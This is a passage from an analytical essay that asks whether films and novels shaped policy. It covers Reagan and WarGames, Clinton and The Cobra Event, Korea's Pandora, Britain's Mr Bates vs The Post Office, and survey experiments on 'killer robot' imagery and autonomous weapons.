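If the film influenced the directive's content, it most likely did so through the addition of computers, which PD-24 had not specifically covered. In a comparison of the old and proposed policies, a CIA reviewer objected that the NSA had shown no expertise in computer security and would gain too much power. Notes in the CIA files show that the agency's deputy director then persuaded the drafters to take computers out, and that the NSA put them back in a new draft in February 1984. If officials had believed that Reagan wanted a policy on computer security because of the film he saw in June, the CIA could hardly have had the subject removed, so the NSA's persistence explains the final text better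 than the film does.

Other parts of the government were also calling for a computer security policy. In October 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that the government needed a comprehensive one. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), GAO judged the directive broadly in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended. Telephones and computers were also merging, so anyone revising a telecommunications policy from 1977 would soon have had to deal with computers. The claim that *WarGames* contributed to the directive passes all four checks, but most of the policy work would probably have happened without the film, perhaps more slowly.

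Senior officials' interest did not last either. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who distrusted the NSA, sponsored a law that overrode Reagan's directive. The directive's committees kept issuing rules for a while, but Kaplan writes that the issue vanished from high-level politics. Real intrusions revived it a dozen years later, and senior officials were shocked by a danger their predecessors had already described.

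### WarGames in Congress

Congress used the film more openly. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committee members watched clips from it at important hearings. In its 1984 report on what became the first federal computer crime law, the House Judiciary Committee called the film "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial and access other machines.

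By then the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee named after their telephone area code, had also spent months breaking into other people's computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. BRG's *Nervous System* describes how one of them, seventeen-year-old Neal Patrick, testified to a House committee on 26 September 1983. Patrick, a fan of *WarGames*, appeared alongside the laboratory's embarrassed head of security. The film gave the committee a story and Patrick showed that part of it was true, so it is hard to say which did more to win the committee's attention. Without the film's publicity, a teenage hacker might well have attracted less attention.

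The effort to pass a law was older than both. Legislators had been examining computer crime for about a decade, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on such a bill in September 1982, nine months before the film opened. Prosecutors also complained that they were pursuing computer crime with ill-suited laws on wire fraud, embezzlement and stolen property, as FBI testimony from October 1983 in the Reagan Library illustrates. *WarGames* probably helped to get a law passed in 1984 by making the subject vivid and urgent, but Congress already knew about the problem.

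The film may have had more influence on whom legislators thought of as the criminal. Dishonest employees with passwords were a greater danger than outsiders with modems, but less dramatic on screen. The encyclopedia article *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984* quotes a House report that singled out hackers who could "trespass into both private and public computer systems", while acknowledging that nobody could measure the extent of computer crime.

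### Clinton's thriller

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in November 1997, a mad scientist infects New York with an engineered virus that attacks the nervous system. Preston had made his name with *The Hot Zone*, a factual book about Ebola, and wrote in the novel's preface that its science was real or possible. *Terrorists and biological weapons*, by the historian Wright (2006), gives the fullest account of what happened next. Wright interviewed nine people involved in American policy on biological terrorism.

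Clinton heard about the novel at a private gathering at Hilton Head, South Carolina, in late December 1997. According to his memoirs, he asked Craig Venter, a scientist known for sequencing genes, whether terrorists could build new viruses or combine smallpox with another deadly virus. Venter said they could and urged him to read *The Cobra Event*. Clinton was therefore asking whether such a plot was possible before he read the book.

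Even so, the novel evidently alarmed Clinton. Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse*, a book review drawing on a later history by three New York Times reporters, recounts that he asked friends, cabinet members and even Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, what they thought of the novel. After a meeting on another subject, he took John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, into the Oval Office and asked whether a terrorist could unleash such a plague, and Hamre answered that the scenario was "theoretically plausible".

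On 10 April 1998, Clinton, his national security team and several cabinet members met seven outside experts. USIS's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998) gave the subject as genetic engineering and biological weapons, and described the president's interest as "longstanding". According to Wright, Clinton raised the novel's themes and asked whether the fears were justified, and the experts assured him that they were. Six weeks later he announced three directives. Presidential Decision Directive 62 created a national coordinator for counterterrorism, and the other two dealt with computer networks and the survival of the government after an attack. In June he asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against chemical and biological terrorism. This was roughly seven times what Congress had authorised in 1996 to prepare American communities for such attacks,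 though the two sums covered different programmes.

Critics at the time thought the novel had influenced the policy, and MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the spending an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction. But Clinton had many other reasons to act. In March 1995, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people, after earlier attempts to use anthrax had failed. A presidential directive later that year gave the Public Health Service the job of coordinating medical help after a biological or chemical attack, and in 1996 Congress paid for training local emergency crews. American officials were also worried about Iraq. In October 1997, a month before the novel appeared, a Pentagon panel recommended another $1 billion for chemical and biological defence. In February 1998, Ken Alibek, a former deputy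 head of the Soviet germ weapons programme, told American television viewers that the programme's weapons could have killed everyone on earth several times over.

Clinton gave his own ranking of these causes in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999). Asked how he had become interested, he began with the World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo subway attack and the Oklahoma City bombing, and then the size of the Soviet programmes. He mentioned *The Cobra Event* only later, saying that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong" and that Preston's sources had seemed fairly credible. A president defending a budget has reason to play down a thriller, so his account is not conclusive. But Steven Simon, a counterterrorism aide, also told Wright that he thought Clinton had made up his mind about the threat before the April meeting.

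The novel most plausibly influenced the subject of that meeting. Earlier programmes had mostly prepared local crews for known weapons, whereas the April discussion was about engineered ones. Yet the June request set aside $51 million for a stockpile of medicines and only $10 million for research, including gene sequencing. Most of the money would have been just as useful against ordinary anthrax. *The Cobra Event* probably strengthened a fear that Clinton already had and prompted him to put it to experts, but the evidence doesn't support crediting it with the whole programme.

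### Who answered, and what the presidents asked

The experts who told Clinton that the novel was plausible were not independent of it. Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service, had advised Preston while he was writing it, and Venter had recommended the finished book. Both attended the April meeting and, with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, had helped the White House choose the other experts. Young then drafted the group's report, which asked for almost $2 billion over five years. Several members also had business interests in the subject. Venter's field was gene sequencing, and another expert worked for a company seeking a contract to make smallpox vaccine.

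This doesn't mean they were wrong, but Clinton could easily have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation of what he had read, when some of it was the same opinion repeated. Reagan was in a similar position with *WarGames*. Ware had advised both the screenwriters and the NSA, and the official who answered Reagan's question had worked for the NSA and went on to write a policy that greatly enlarged its powers.

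The wording of the question matters too, because a story makes people ask whether something *could* happen, and experts can nearly always say yes. If an engineered plague would kill half a million people, an honest expert will agree that it could happen whether the chance is one in a hundred a year or one in a million. The average toll per year is 5,000 deaths in the first case and half a death in the second.

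Terrorism specialists who began with past attacks were less alarmed. Wright describes how Paul Pillar of the CIA argued that the focus on chemical and biological weapons drew money and attention away from likelier attacks, and recalled that emergency exercises always featured such weapons. None of the seven experts at the April meeting made this argument. Less than three months after Clinton announced the directives, al-Qaeda killed 224 people at two American embassies in Africa with ordinary explosives. The danger from biological weapons was real, as letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, but that attack was far smaller than the one in the novel. Clinton did separate possibility from probability in the 1999 interview, saying that Americans probably shouldn't worry much about an attack in the very near term, but that a group was highly likely to attempt or threaten one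 within a few years.

### Synthetic experience

In *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that people process a story partly as if they were witnessing its events, even impossible ones. The resulting "synthetic experience" can change what people believe, reinforce what they already think, or crowd out knowledge from other sources. The idea is close to transportation, but Daniel and Musgrave argue that it applies to the officials who run foreign policy as well as to the public.

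Their main example is Tom Clancy, whose thrillers had many readers in Washington. In October 1986, after his Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, Reagan recommended that Margaret Thatcher read *Red Storm Rising*, Clancy's novel about a Soviet attack on Western Europe, as a good guide to Soviet intentions. Reagan was treating a novel as information, but he had distrusted Soviet intentions for decades, so he may have liked the novel because he agreed with it.

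A better example involves Richard Clarke, the White House official who organised Clinton's April meeting and became the first national coordinator. The 9/11 Commission reported that Clarke had worried about terrorists using aircraft as weapons since the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. He attributed this concern more to Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. Here fiction gave an official an idea that his normal sources had not impressed on him. He was speaking years later, though, and the idea did not lead to a general defence against such attacks.

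Reagan and Clinton fit the theory only in part. Someone who had absorbed *WarGames* as an experience would not need to ask a general whether it could happen. Reagan asked, and so did Clinton, who also paid attention to who Preston's sources were. The stories seem to have given them a detailed picture and a reason to raise the subject, while people they trusted seem to have convinced them that it could happen. Daniel and Musgrave present their cases as evidence that the theory is plausible, and cases chosen for that purpose can't show how many officials read Clancy and did nothing.

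### Experiments on officials

Researchers have tested stories on officials less senior than a president. Brownson, Dodson and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers*, randomly gave nearly 300 American state officials one of four versions of a policy brief on breast cancer screening. The brief relied on either data or a personal story, with either statewide or local figures. Most officials found their brief understandable and credible, whichever version they received. Legislators said they were most likely to use the data brief with statewide figures, while their staff said they were most likely to use the story with statewide figures.

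So elected officials do not necessarily respond best to stories. But staff prepare much of what legislators read, and a story that impresses an aide may reach the legislator as a briefing. The result is tentative, because dividing 300 people by both job and brief leaves small groups, in which one brief could easily come out ahead by chance. The researchers also measured what officials said they would do with a brief, rather than how anyone voted.

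In a larger experiment, a story provoked resistance. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2016) showed 496 state legislators a message about neighbourhoods without shops selling fresh food. It told the story of either one person or a whole community, with or without a map of such neighbourhoods nationwide. On its own, the individual's story produced more objections and fewer supportive thoughts than the other versions, but adding the map removed this disadvantage. Transportation theory predicts that an absorbing story will reduce such objections. Legislators may be quicker to argue back, or one person's troubles may have seemed a poor reason for a law.

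Neither experiment used catastrophe fiction, and reading a short account in a policy brief is very different from watching a two-hour film. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, pooled 162 comparisons in which political elites and members of the public had received the same experimental treatment, and found that the two groups usually responded in much the same way. If that holds for films, a disaster story will shift most officials' views a little, for a few weeks. But some officials can ask a general the question it raises and have an answer within a week.

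## Pandora, Mr Bates vs The Post Office and changes of national policy

Reagan and Clinton questioned generals and scientists mostly in private. In two later cases, millions of people watched a drama, and within months the government announced a policy addressing the problem it depicted. The South Korean film *Pandora*, about a disaster at a nuclear plant, opened on 7 December 2016, and in June 2017 President Moon Jae-in announced that the country would build no more reactors. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a British television series about faulty accounting software, finished on 4 January 2024, and the prime minister promised a new law six days later. The evidence that the drama influenced policy is far stronger in the British case.

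### A reactor film and a presidential campaign

In *Pandora*, an earthquake cripples an ageing nuclear plant, and a young worker gives his life to prevent something worse. According to Gazette's *Special Report*, the director, Park Jung-woo, spent more than four years on the film and modelled the accident on the 2011 Fukushima disaster. He modelled the plant on Kori, the country's oldest, near Busan. According to the Korea Times (2022), the film closes with a message that other nations are shutting reactors while Korea plans more. The film grossed about $32 million, which at Korean ticket prices implies somewhat more than four million viewers, or fewer than one Korean in ten.

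Moon, then the opposition's leading contender for president, reportedly saw the film in Busan on 18 December 2016, wept, and said afterwards that the country should give up nuclear power. His opponents later often said that he had taken his energy policy from a disaster film.

Moon's record doesn't support them. He had run for president in 2012 promising to build no new reactors and not to extend the lives of old ones, and he was criticising plans for two more reactors near Kori before *Pandora* opened. On 12 September 2016, twelve weeks before the release, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Gyeongju, in the part of the country with the most reactors. It was the strongest since Korea began recording earthquakes with instruments. As with *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island, the film and the real event were too close together to separate their effects on the public, though this time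 the real event came first.

Even hostile accounts of the policy attribute it to causes other than *Pandora*. *공포의 값비싼 대가* (2017), a pro-nuclear report whose title means "the high price of fear", blamed foreign-funded environmental groups, exaggerated fear of Fukushima, a 2014 corruption scandal over supplies to the state nuclear company, and fear of earthquakes. Carnegie Endowment (2017) traced Moon's campaign pledge mainly to public concern about nuclear safety and air pollution. The pledge covered coal as well as nuclear power, and *Pandora* is not about coal.

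A change of government did more to shift nuclear policy than any of these fears. Richardson's chapter in *Protesting Policy and Practice in South Korea's Nuclear Energy Industry* shows that neither Fukushima nor strong opposition from civil society had turned the government away from nuclear power. But two days after the film opened, parliament impeached President Park Geun-hye over a corruption scandal unrelated to energy. The constitutional court removed her in March 2017, and Moon won the early election in May by 17 points. If *Pandora* had shifted its viewers by 12 points, the upper end of what experiments suggest, it would have moved the whole electorate by about one point.

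Moon announced on 19 June that Korea would "move towards a nuclear-free era". He was speaking at a ceremony to close Kori's first reactor. That closure had already been decided when the film came out. The planned change was large: *文在寅大統領の脱核宣言とエネルギー事情* (Nakagawa, 2017), a Japanese article on the declaration, counted 24 reactors in operation in 2016, three under construction and six in preparation. *South Korea Reverses Course* (2017), published by the American Nuclear Society's ANS Nuclear Cafe, called the move "stunning but not wholly unexpected".

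### What 471 citizens decided

Moon let a citizens' panel decide one question, whether to finish Shin Kori 5 and 6, two reactors already under construction. An independent commission first surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent wanted to stop and 36 percent had no view. It then chose a panel that matched the population, including in its opinions on the reactors. The 471 panelists who stayed to the end read material from both sides for a month and met for a long weekend in October 2017. In the final vote, 59.5 percent were for finishing the reactors and 40.5 percent for stopping, and the government resumed construction.

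The panel was less favorable to nuclear power in general. In the longer term, 53 percent wanted Korea to rely on it less, and only about 10 percent wanted Korea to rely on it more. Moon's broad direction therefore had the support of a narrow majority, but the film's most immediate demand did not have majority support.

This evidence can't measure the effect of *Pandora*, because nobody asked the same people the same questions before it opened. But a large and lasting effect on policy support seems unlikely, since nine months after the release more Koreans wanted the two reactors than opposed them, and a month of study widened the gap.

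The policy did not outlast Moon's presidency. Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, and as early as June 2017 Hibbs (2017) pointed out in *Moon's Phase-Out* that Moon had only that long to make the change. Existing reactors were to run until their licences expired, which for the newest meant decades, so a successor could simply start ordering new ones again. Yoon Suk-yeol promised to do so, won the 2022 election and revived two cancelled reactors. His government's electricity plan of early 2025 called for more.

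If the reports of the Busan screening are right, the claim about Moon passes the checks on exposure and reaction, and the decision plainly fits the film. But the claim fails the check on rival causes, because Moon had already held the position for at least four years. A politician who goes to see a film he agrees with and talks to reporters on the way out is using the film to promote his position. The film may have strengthened Moon's conviction, but it can hardly have been the source of it.

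### Twenty years before the broadcast

*Mr Bates vs The Post Office* is a docudrama, in which actors retell real events. From 1999 the Post Office, which the British state owns, installed Horizon, an accounting system made by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran its branches cover them with their own money, and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft and false accounting. By 2015 courts had wrongly convicted more than 900 people, some of whom went to prison. The Post Office itself brought the cases against about 700 of them.

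Almost all of this was public knowledge long before 2024. The trade magazine Computer Weekly began reporting the story in 2009, the year Alan Bates, a subpostmaster who had lost his branch, founded a campaign group. A Commons committee questioned the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, in 2015, according to the Conservative MP Harris, who took part. Bates and 554 others won in the High Court in 2019, though legal costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in batches in 2021. The government set up an inquiry in September 2020 and gave it the power to compel witnesses in June 2021, according to a Scottish Parliament briefing.

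None of it held the public's attention for long. The inquiry took evidence for almost two years but went "relatively unnoticed", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon IT scandal inquiry*.

### From broadcast to Act

ITV, Britain's largest commercial channel, showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* on four consecutive nights. Episodes drew an average of 9.75 million viewers within a week, and the last drew 10.32 million, according to the BBC's *Post Office drama finale seen by more than 10 million* (2024).

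| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | Ministers introduce a bill to fund compensation |
| 1 to 4 January 2024 | ITV broadcasts the series |
| 8 January | The Post Office minister makes a statement to the Commons |
| 9 January | Vennells, facing a petition with over a million signatures, says she will return her honour |
| 10 January | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces a law to clear the convicted |
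| 25 January | The compensation bill becomes law |
| 13 March | Ministers introduce the bill to quash the convictions |
| 24 May | The bill becomes law and the convictions fall at once |

The mass exoneration came 144 days after the first episode. The compensation Act was not a result of the drama, though people sometimes count it as one. Westminster Brief's *Post Office (Horizon System) Compensation Act 2024* (2024) shows that ministers had introduced it a month before the broadcast and that it had cleared the Commons before Christmas.

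YouGov was already tracking the Post Office's reputation, so this case has a measurement from the day before the series began, which most films lack. *Mr Bates has taken the Post Office's brand to historic lows* reports an overall brand health score of 22.9 on 31 December and 8.4 on 15 January. The true drop was steeper, because each score is an average over the previous four weeks. The 15 January score covered 13 days from before the series and 15 from after it began. If the earlier days averaged about 22.9, the later ones must have averaged about minus 4.

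YouGov's brand index for the Post Office stood at 38.0 on the day in 2020 when the government set up the inquiry, according to City AM's *The Post Office is struggling to recover*. It lost 15 points over three years of court rulings and testimony, so YouGov's description of the brand as "largely resilient" through the earlier years of reporting is a little generous. The index then lost another 14.5 points in about two weeks. *Trust in Post Office drops in wake of Horizon IT scandal* (Gregory, 2024) reports that trust also fell in Savanta's polling, from 83 to 69 percent in the year to April 2024. The Independent reports a ten-point drop in January alone.

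Polls like these can't separate the effect of the series from that of the news coverage it set off, and they measure what people thought of a company, which is different from how they perceive risk. But, unusually, no accident or verdict that week could also have shifted opinion.

Knowledge of the Post Office scandal has lasted. *Awareness of the Infected Blood Scandal*, a survey by IBCA, the body that compensates the infected patients, found in December 2025 that 62 percent of British adults said they knew a lot or a fair amount about the Post Office scandal. The figure was 22 percent for the infected blood scandal, in which the health service gave patients contaminated blood and some 3,000 died. The drama should not be credited with the whole gap, because the figure for the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 was 63 percent without a hit series, and the Post Office inquiry stayed in the news throughout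 2024.

### The payment the Treasury had refused

The best evidence that the drama changed government decisions concerns compensation for subpostmasters. In August 2023 Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, wrote to the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, asking to offer £100,000 to every subpostmaster claiming under the scheme for those who had sued with Bates. In *Second Witness Statement of Rt. Hon Kemi Badenoch MP* (2024), Badenoch quotes the letter and mentions "some initial resistance from the Treasury", which understates it. Hunt's reply, read out in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *6 November 2024* (2024), urged her to explore other options because claimants on other schemes would want the same. In September her officials proposed £75,000, and the Treasury turned them down again.

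On 10 January 2024 Sunak offered £75,000.

Neither the facts of the scandal nor the ministers in charge of it had changed in between. Badenoch told the inquiry that the series had turned compensation from a question of value for money into "a public perception question", according to a BBC report saved by News Sniffer, *Post Office TV drama 'brought urgency', says Badenoch*. Kevin Hollinrake, the Post Office minister, said on oath that few people in government had grasped how serious the scandal was until the series aired. Both had an interest in showing that they had pushed for action and others had blocked it, and Nick Wallis, a journalist who had covered the scandal for years and advised the programme's makers, harshly criticised Badenoch's performance. But the letters date from 2023, when nobody could have known that a television series would make them look good.

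The law to quash the convictions was a bigger step. Until then, each person had to appeal. The official notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* call it "unprecedented and wholly exceptional", and lawyers disliked the idea of Parliament overturning court verdicts. The Institute for Government's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* attributes the law to "huge public pressure".

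With one adjustment, the claim holds up well against the four checks and fits the decisions that were made. The pressure on Sunak came from voters, newspapers and his own MPs, so it hardly matters whether he watched the series himself. Hollinrake told the Commons on 8 January that the drama had reached a much broader audience and that people had been writing to him about it. In the same debate John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary, suggested that there would have been no statement at all without the series (Whittingdale, 2024, *Horizon*, on his own site).

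The rival causes explain why a remedy was available, but they explain its timing poorly. Wallis, in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law*, credits the campaigners, three lawyers and a compensation advisory board with making the Act possible. Hollinrake thought the government would have had to make fixed payments in the end. Luck also played a part. A newspaper analysis reposted by Today in the Markets points to the lull in news after Christmas and to Conservative MPs looking for a cause they could agree on. The party was far behind in the polls, with an election due within a year. Campaigners and lawyers had built the case over two decades, and the series made ministers act on it that January.

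### Real victims, settled facts, one remedy

*Mr Bates vs The Post Office* had three advantages that *Pandora* lacked, and all of them come from its being true.

Unlike the characters who die in *Pandora*, the victims in *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* were real people who could be interviewed and compensated. ITV followed the last episode with a documentary about them, and newspapers could interview the woman whose character watches her shortfall double while she is on the phone to the helpline. MPs had subpostmasters in their constituencies. Some claimants were dying before their money came, which gave ministers a reason to hurry.

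The High Court had ruled on the software in 2019, so the facts were also beyond dispute and the series could take sides without fear of contradiction. The White House could accept everything in *The Day After* and still argue against a nuclear freeze, but the Post Office had no such answer left. Engineers can respond to a film about a reactor accident by explaining why it could not happen in their country.

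Viewers of *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* could see that they wanted the convicted sub-postmasters cleared and compensated. People argued over the method and the cost, but hardly anyone in public life defended leaving the convictions alone. Someone shaken by *Pandora* might want to close every reactor, strengthen them against earthquakes or replace the inspectors, and would still need electricity. The Korean panel wanted two more reactors now and fewer later, which shows how little a frightening film does to settle what policy should follow.

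The British case is good evidence about one possible effect of fiction. Using the same means as an invented story, with actors, a plot and characters to care about, the drama raised the salience of an issue and won elite attention where years of accurate reporting had not. It is almost no evidence about whether a story can convince people that a disputed or future danger is real, because nobody had to be convinced. It is also an extreme case that people remember for its success. Even BAFTA, the British film and television academy, which gave ITV a special award for the drama, describes this level of impact as rare (*ITV*, 2025).

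Ken Loach's 1966 television play *Cathy Come Home*, a partly invented drama about a fictional family who become homeless, is a less useful guide to fiction's influence than it might seem. Euronews (2024) credits it with prompting discussions in the House of Commons and the founding of the housing charity Shelter. The discussions are plausible, but Shelter opened about two weeks after the broadcast, so its founders must have been at work well before it. Like Bates, they could point to real people in making their case.

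Even the Post Office series had little effect on rules about the hazard itself. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption had made it much harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves, and the 2024 Act left it in place. In January 2025, a year after the broadcast, the government had only begun asking the public whether to change it.

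## "Killer robots" and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

The Post Office drama made ministers act on a wrong that a court had already established, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons are trying to prevent a harm that mostly lies in the future. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Most armed drones still need a human operator, and the campaigners want a treaty before that changes.

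A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and critics objected to its language even before the launch. The phrase "killer robots" calls to mind *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer system turns on humanity. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, quotes the Forbes columnist Gregory McNeal, who accused Human Rights Watch, a member of the coalition, of "using scare tactics" to simplify a complicated legal, moral and technical question. The campaigners used "killer robots" because they expected it to get attention. Both sides assumed that images from films shape public opinion, and disagreed only over whether this was a good thing.

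Many people still assume that fiction changes beliefs about technological risk. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says popular culture has "huge power" over people's thinking. *Adopting AI* (2023), which analyzes American surveys from 2018 and 2020, suggests films such as *The Terminator* as one possible reason autonomous weapons had less support than AI for defending computer networks, but doesn't test the idea.

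### Changing the words

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, put questions about autonomous weapons into a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex, education, party and several other characteristics. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55 percent opposed the weapons, nearly 40 percent strongly, and 53 percent supported the new campaign for a ban.

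In the first question, half the sample read about weapons in dry military language and the other half read about "lethal robots". In a second question, half read "autonomous weapons" and half "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to the answers, and the small differences were within the survey's margin of error. Carpenter concluded that the campaigners were channelling a fear that already existed.

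One reader of Carpenter's blog post had the opposite worry, that a comic-book phrase would make a serious subject look silly. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that too, and had found little effect in either direction.

She and her colleague Kevin Young extended this work in a 2018 article in International Studies Quarterly, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They again surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and randomly varied both the label for the weapons and the order of the questions. Everyone was asked which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If thinking of *The Terminator* makes people hostile to armed machines, those who had just been asked about robot films should have been more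 opposed.

Neither manipulation had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The label still had no significant effect when Young and Carpenter controlled statistically for other influences that might be hiding one. This result may not independently confirm the earlier finding, though, since both analyses concern 1,000 Americans and the later one may well use the same answers.

These null results rule out a large effect but not a small one, because with 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about six points. Two words in a question, or a checklist of titles, would probably have only a small effect.

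The experiment also has a limit that a larger sample would not remove. By 2013 most Americans probably knew *The Terminator* or its sequels, and someone who read "autonomous weapons" may have pictured a metal skeleton with red eyes whatever the wording. Young and Carpenter could randomly assign who was reminded of the films, but not who already knew them. Their result is strong evidence against the claim that the campaign's vocabulary frightened the public, but much weaker evidence about whether thirty years of robot films had done so.

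### The most devoted viewers

Young and Carpenter did find that people who reported seeing a lot of science fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and that the difference was larger when the survey asked about films first. They found this only among the most avid fans, and concluded that killer robot fiction strongly affects that subculture but has no significant effect on everybody else.

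The first half of this is only a correlation, so "effect" is too strong a word. Researchers randomly assigned which label people read and the order in which they answered, but not whether they watched science fiction, and people who already distrust powerful machines may enjoy films in which the machines run amok. The same problem affects surveys that link science fiction viewing to attitudes to AI in general.

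The second half is better evidence, because the order of the questions was random among the fans too. It suggests that reminding fans of films they had already seen made them more hostile to the weapons, at least for the next few minutes. But there can't have been many fans. If the most avid viewers made up a tenth of the sample, about 50 answered the film questions first and 50 answered them last, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points. Only a very large difference would be statistically significant in groups that small, and such differences often shrink when researchers repeat a study. Half the sample also answered questions about armed robots before listing the films they had seen, which may have jogged their memories and changed who counted as a fan.

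Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction. Respondents instead gave philosophical, moral and tactical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. This fits the idea that people oppose the weapons on their merits, although people are bad at identifying where their ideas came from. If Appel and Richter are right about the sleeper effect, someone could sincerely repeat a claim from a half-forgotten film as their own reason.

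Carpenter made another argument against blaming Hollywood in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Carpenter, 2013). American film and television contain many kinds of armed robots, and many of them are not apocalyptic. The hero of the second *Terminator* film is one example. If people took their opinions from the screen, they could as easily have become fond of such machines, so something else must explain why the frightening version dominates the debate about weapons. Carpenter suspected that people were already uneasy about automated killing and turned to the story that matched their unease.

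### Scenarios that do change answers

Opinion on autonomous weapons isn't fixed, however. Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, ran experiments in which some people read about a situation where the weapons would be useful, for example because they protected soldiers. His *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) reports that support rises when the weapons seem more necessary. In *Adopting AI*, average support similarly rose from 2.03 to 2.31 on the survey's scale when the scenario was severe.

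Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had primed people with machines that went haywire, turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians. She thought the fairest measure was a plain question with no scenario.

Horowitz and Carpenter largely agreed about the results but disagreed about which number should be called public opinion. Since a favourable scenario raises support for autonomous weapons, an unfavourable one might well lower it, and *The Terminator* is more or less a long, vivid scenario in which a weapon turns on its masters. Testing the film's effect would require showing it to a random half of a sample, which neither of them did. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, which covers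 France, India, Japan and the United States, Bode and colleagues (2024) write that relatively little is known about whether these stories influence different publics, and that most opinion research looks at one country at a time.

A plain statement of the risks may be enough to change public support for autonomous weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varied what people read about the danger of hitting the wrong target and about who the enemy was. Support changed with the information about the danger but not with the identity of the enemy. This is consistent with the pooled experiments on persuasion, in which stories had no detectable advantage over plain explanations in changing beliefs.

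### How campaigners used the imagery

The label may have been useful even if it did not frighten the public. Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that "killer robots" had always been meant more to engage journalists, and she thought it had done so. Newspapers illustrated stories about the treaty talks with pictures of Terminators. The campaigners used such language mostly in press releases and short quotations, and saved their detailed arguments for longer reporting. The likely benefit was more attention to the issue, as with the website visits that followed the publicity for *The Day After Tomorrow*, but nobody seems to have measured whether the extra coverage made the issue matter more to the people who saw it.

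For a study published in 2016, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events as an observer. She studied what theorists call constitutive effects, in which a story supplies the ideas and vocabulary people use to discuss a problem but doesn't cause any particular decision. These methods suit the question well, because a researcher can watch campaigners decide when a film reference will help them and when it will make them look foolish. However, these methods can't show what the campaign would have achieved under a less dramatic name.

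The phrase "killer robots" at least did little to put ordinary people off. Carpenter's respondents supported the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" about equally.

### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 some of the campaigners' allies made their own catastrophe fiction. *Slaughterbots* is an eight-minute film by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It opens with a chief executive at a product launch showing off a hand-sized drone that recognises faces and kills with a tiny explosive charge. Unknown people then use swarms of the drones against politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists and that the time to act is short.

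The film-makers avoided the premise of *The Terminator*, in which machines develop a will of their own and rebel. Their drones are frightening because they are cheap and obey whoever buys them. This made the film harder to dismiss as a fantasy about evil machines, and closer to what the diplomats were discussing.

Russell presented the film in Geneva at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to the institute's own announcement, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017). Government experts were meeting there that week under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Common Dreams (2017), a left-leaning American news site, reported that the aim was to raise support for a ban and put pressure on those experts.

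The film passed two million views on YouTube, and CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from Russell's own research centre, mentions heavy press coverage and discussion at think tanks, including the Center for a New American Security. Some of that discussion was hostile. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center, argued that the plot required governments to mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and have no defence against them. None of this measures whether the film changed anyone's beliefs, and its makers don't seem to have surveyed its audience.

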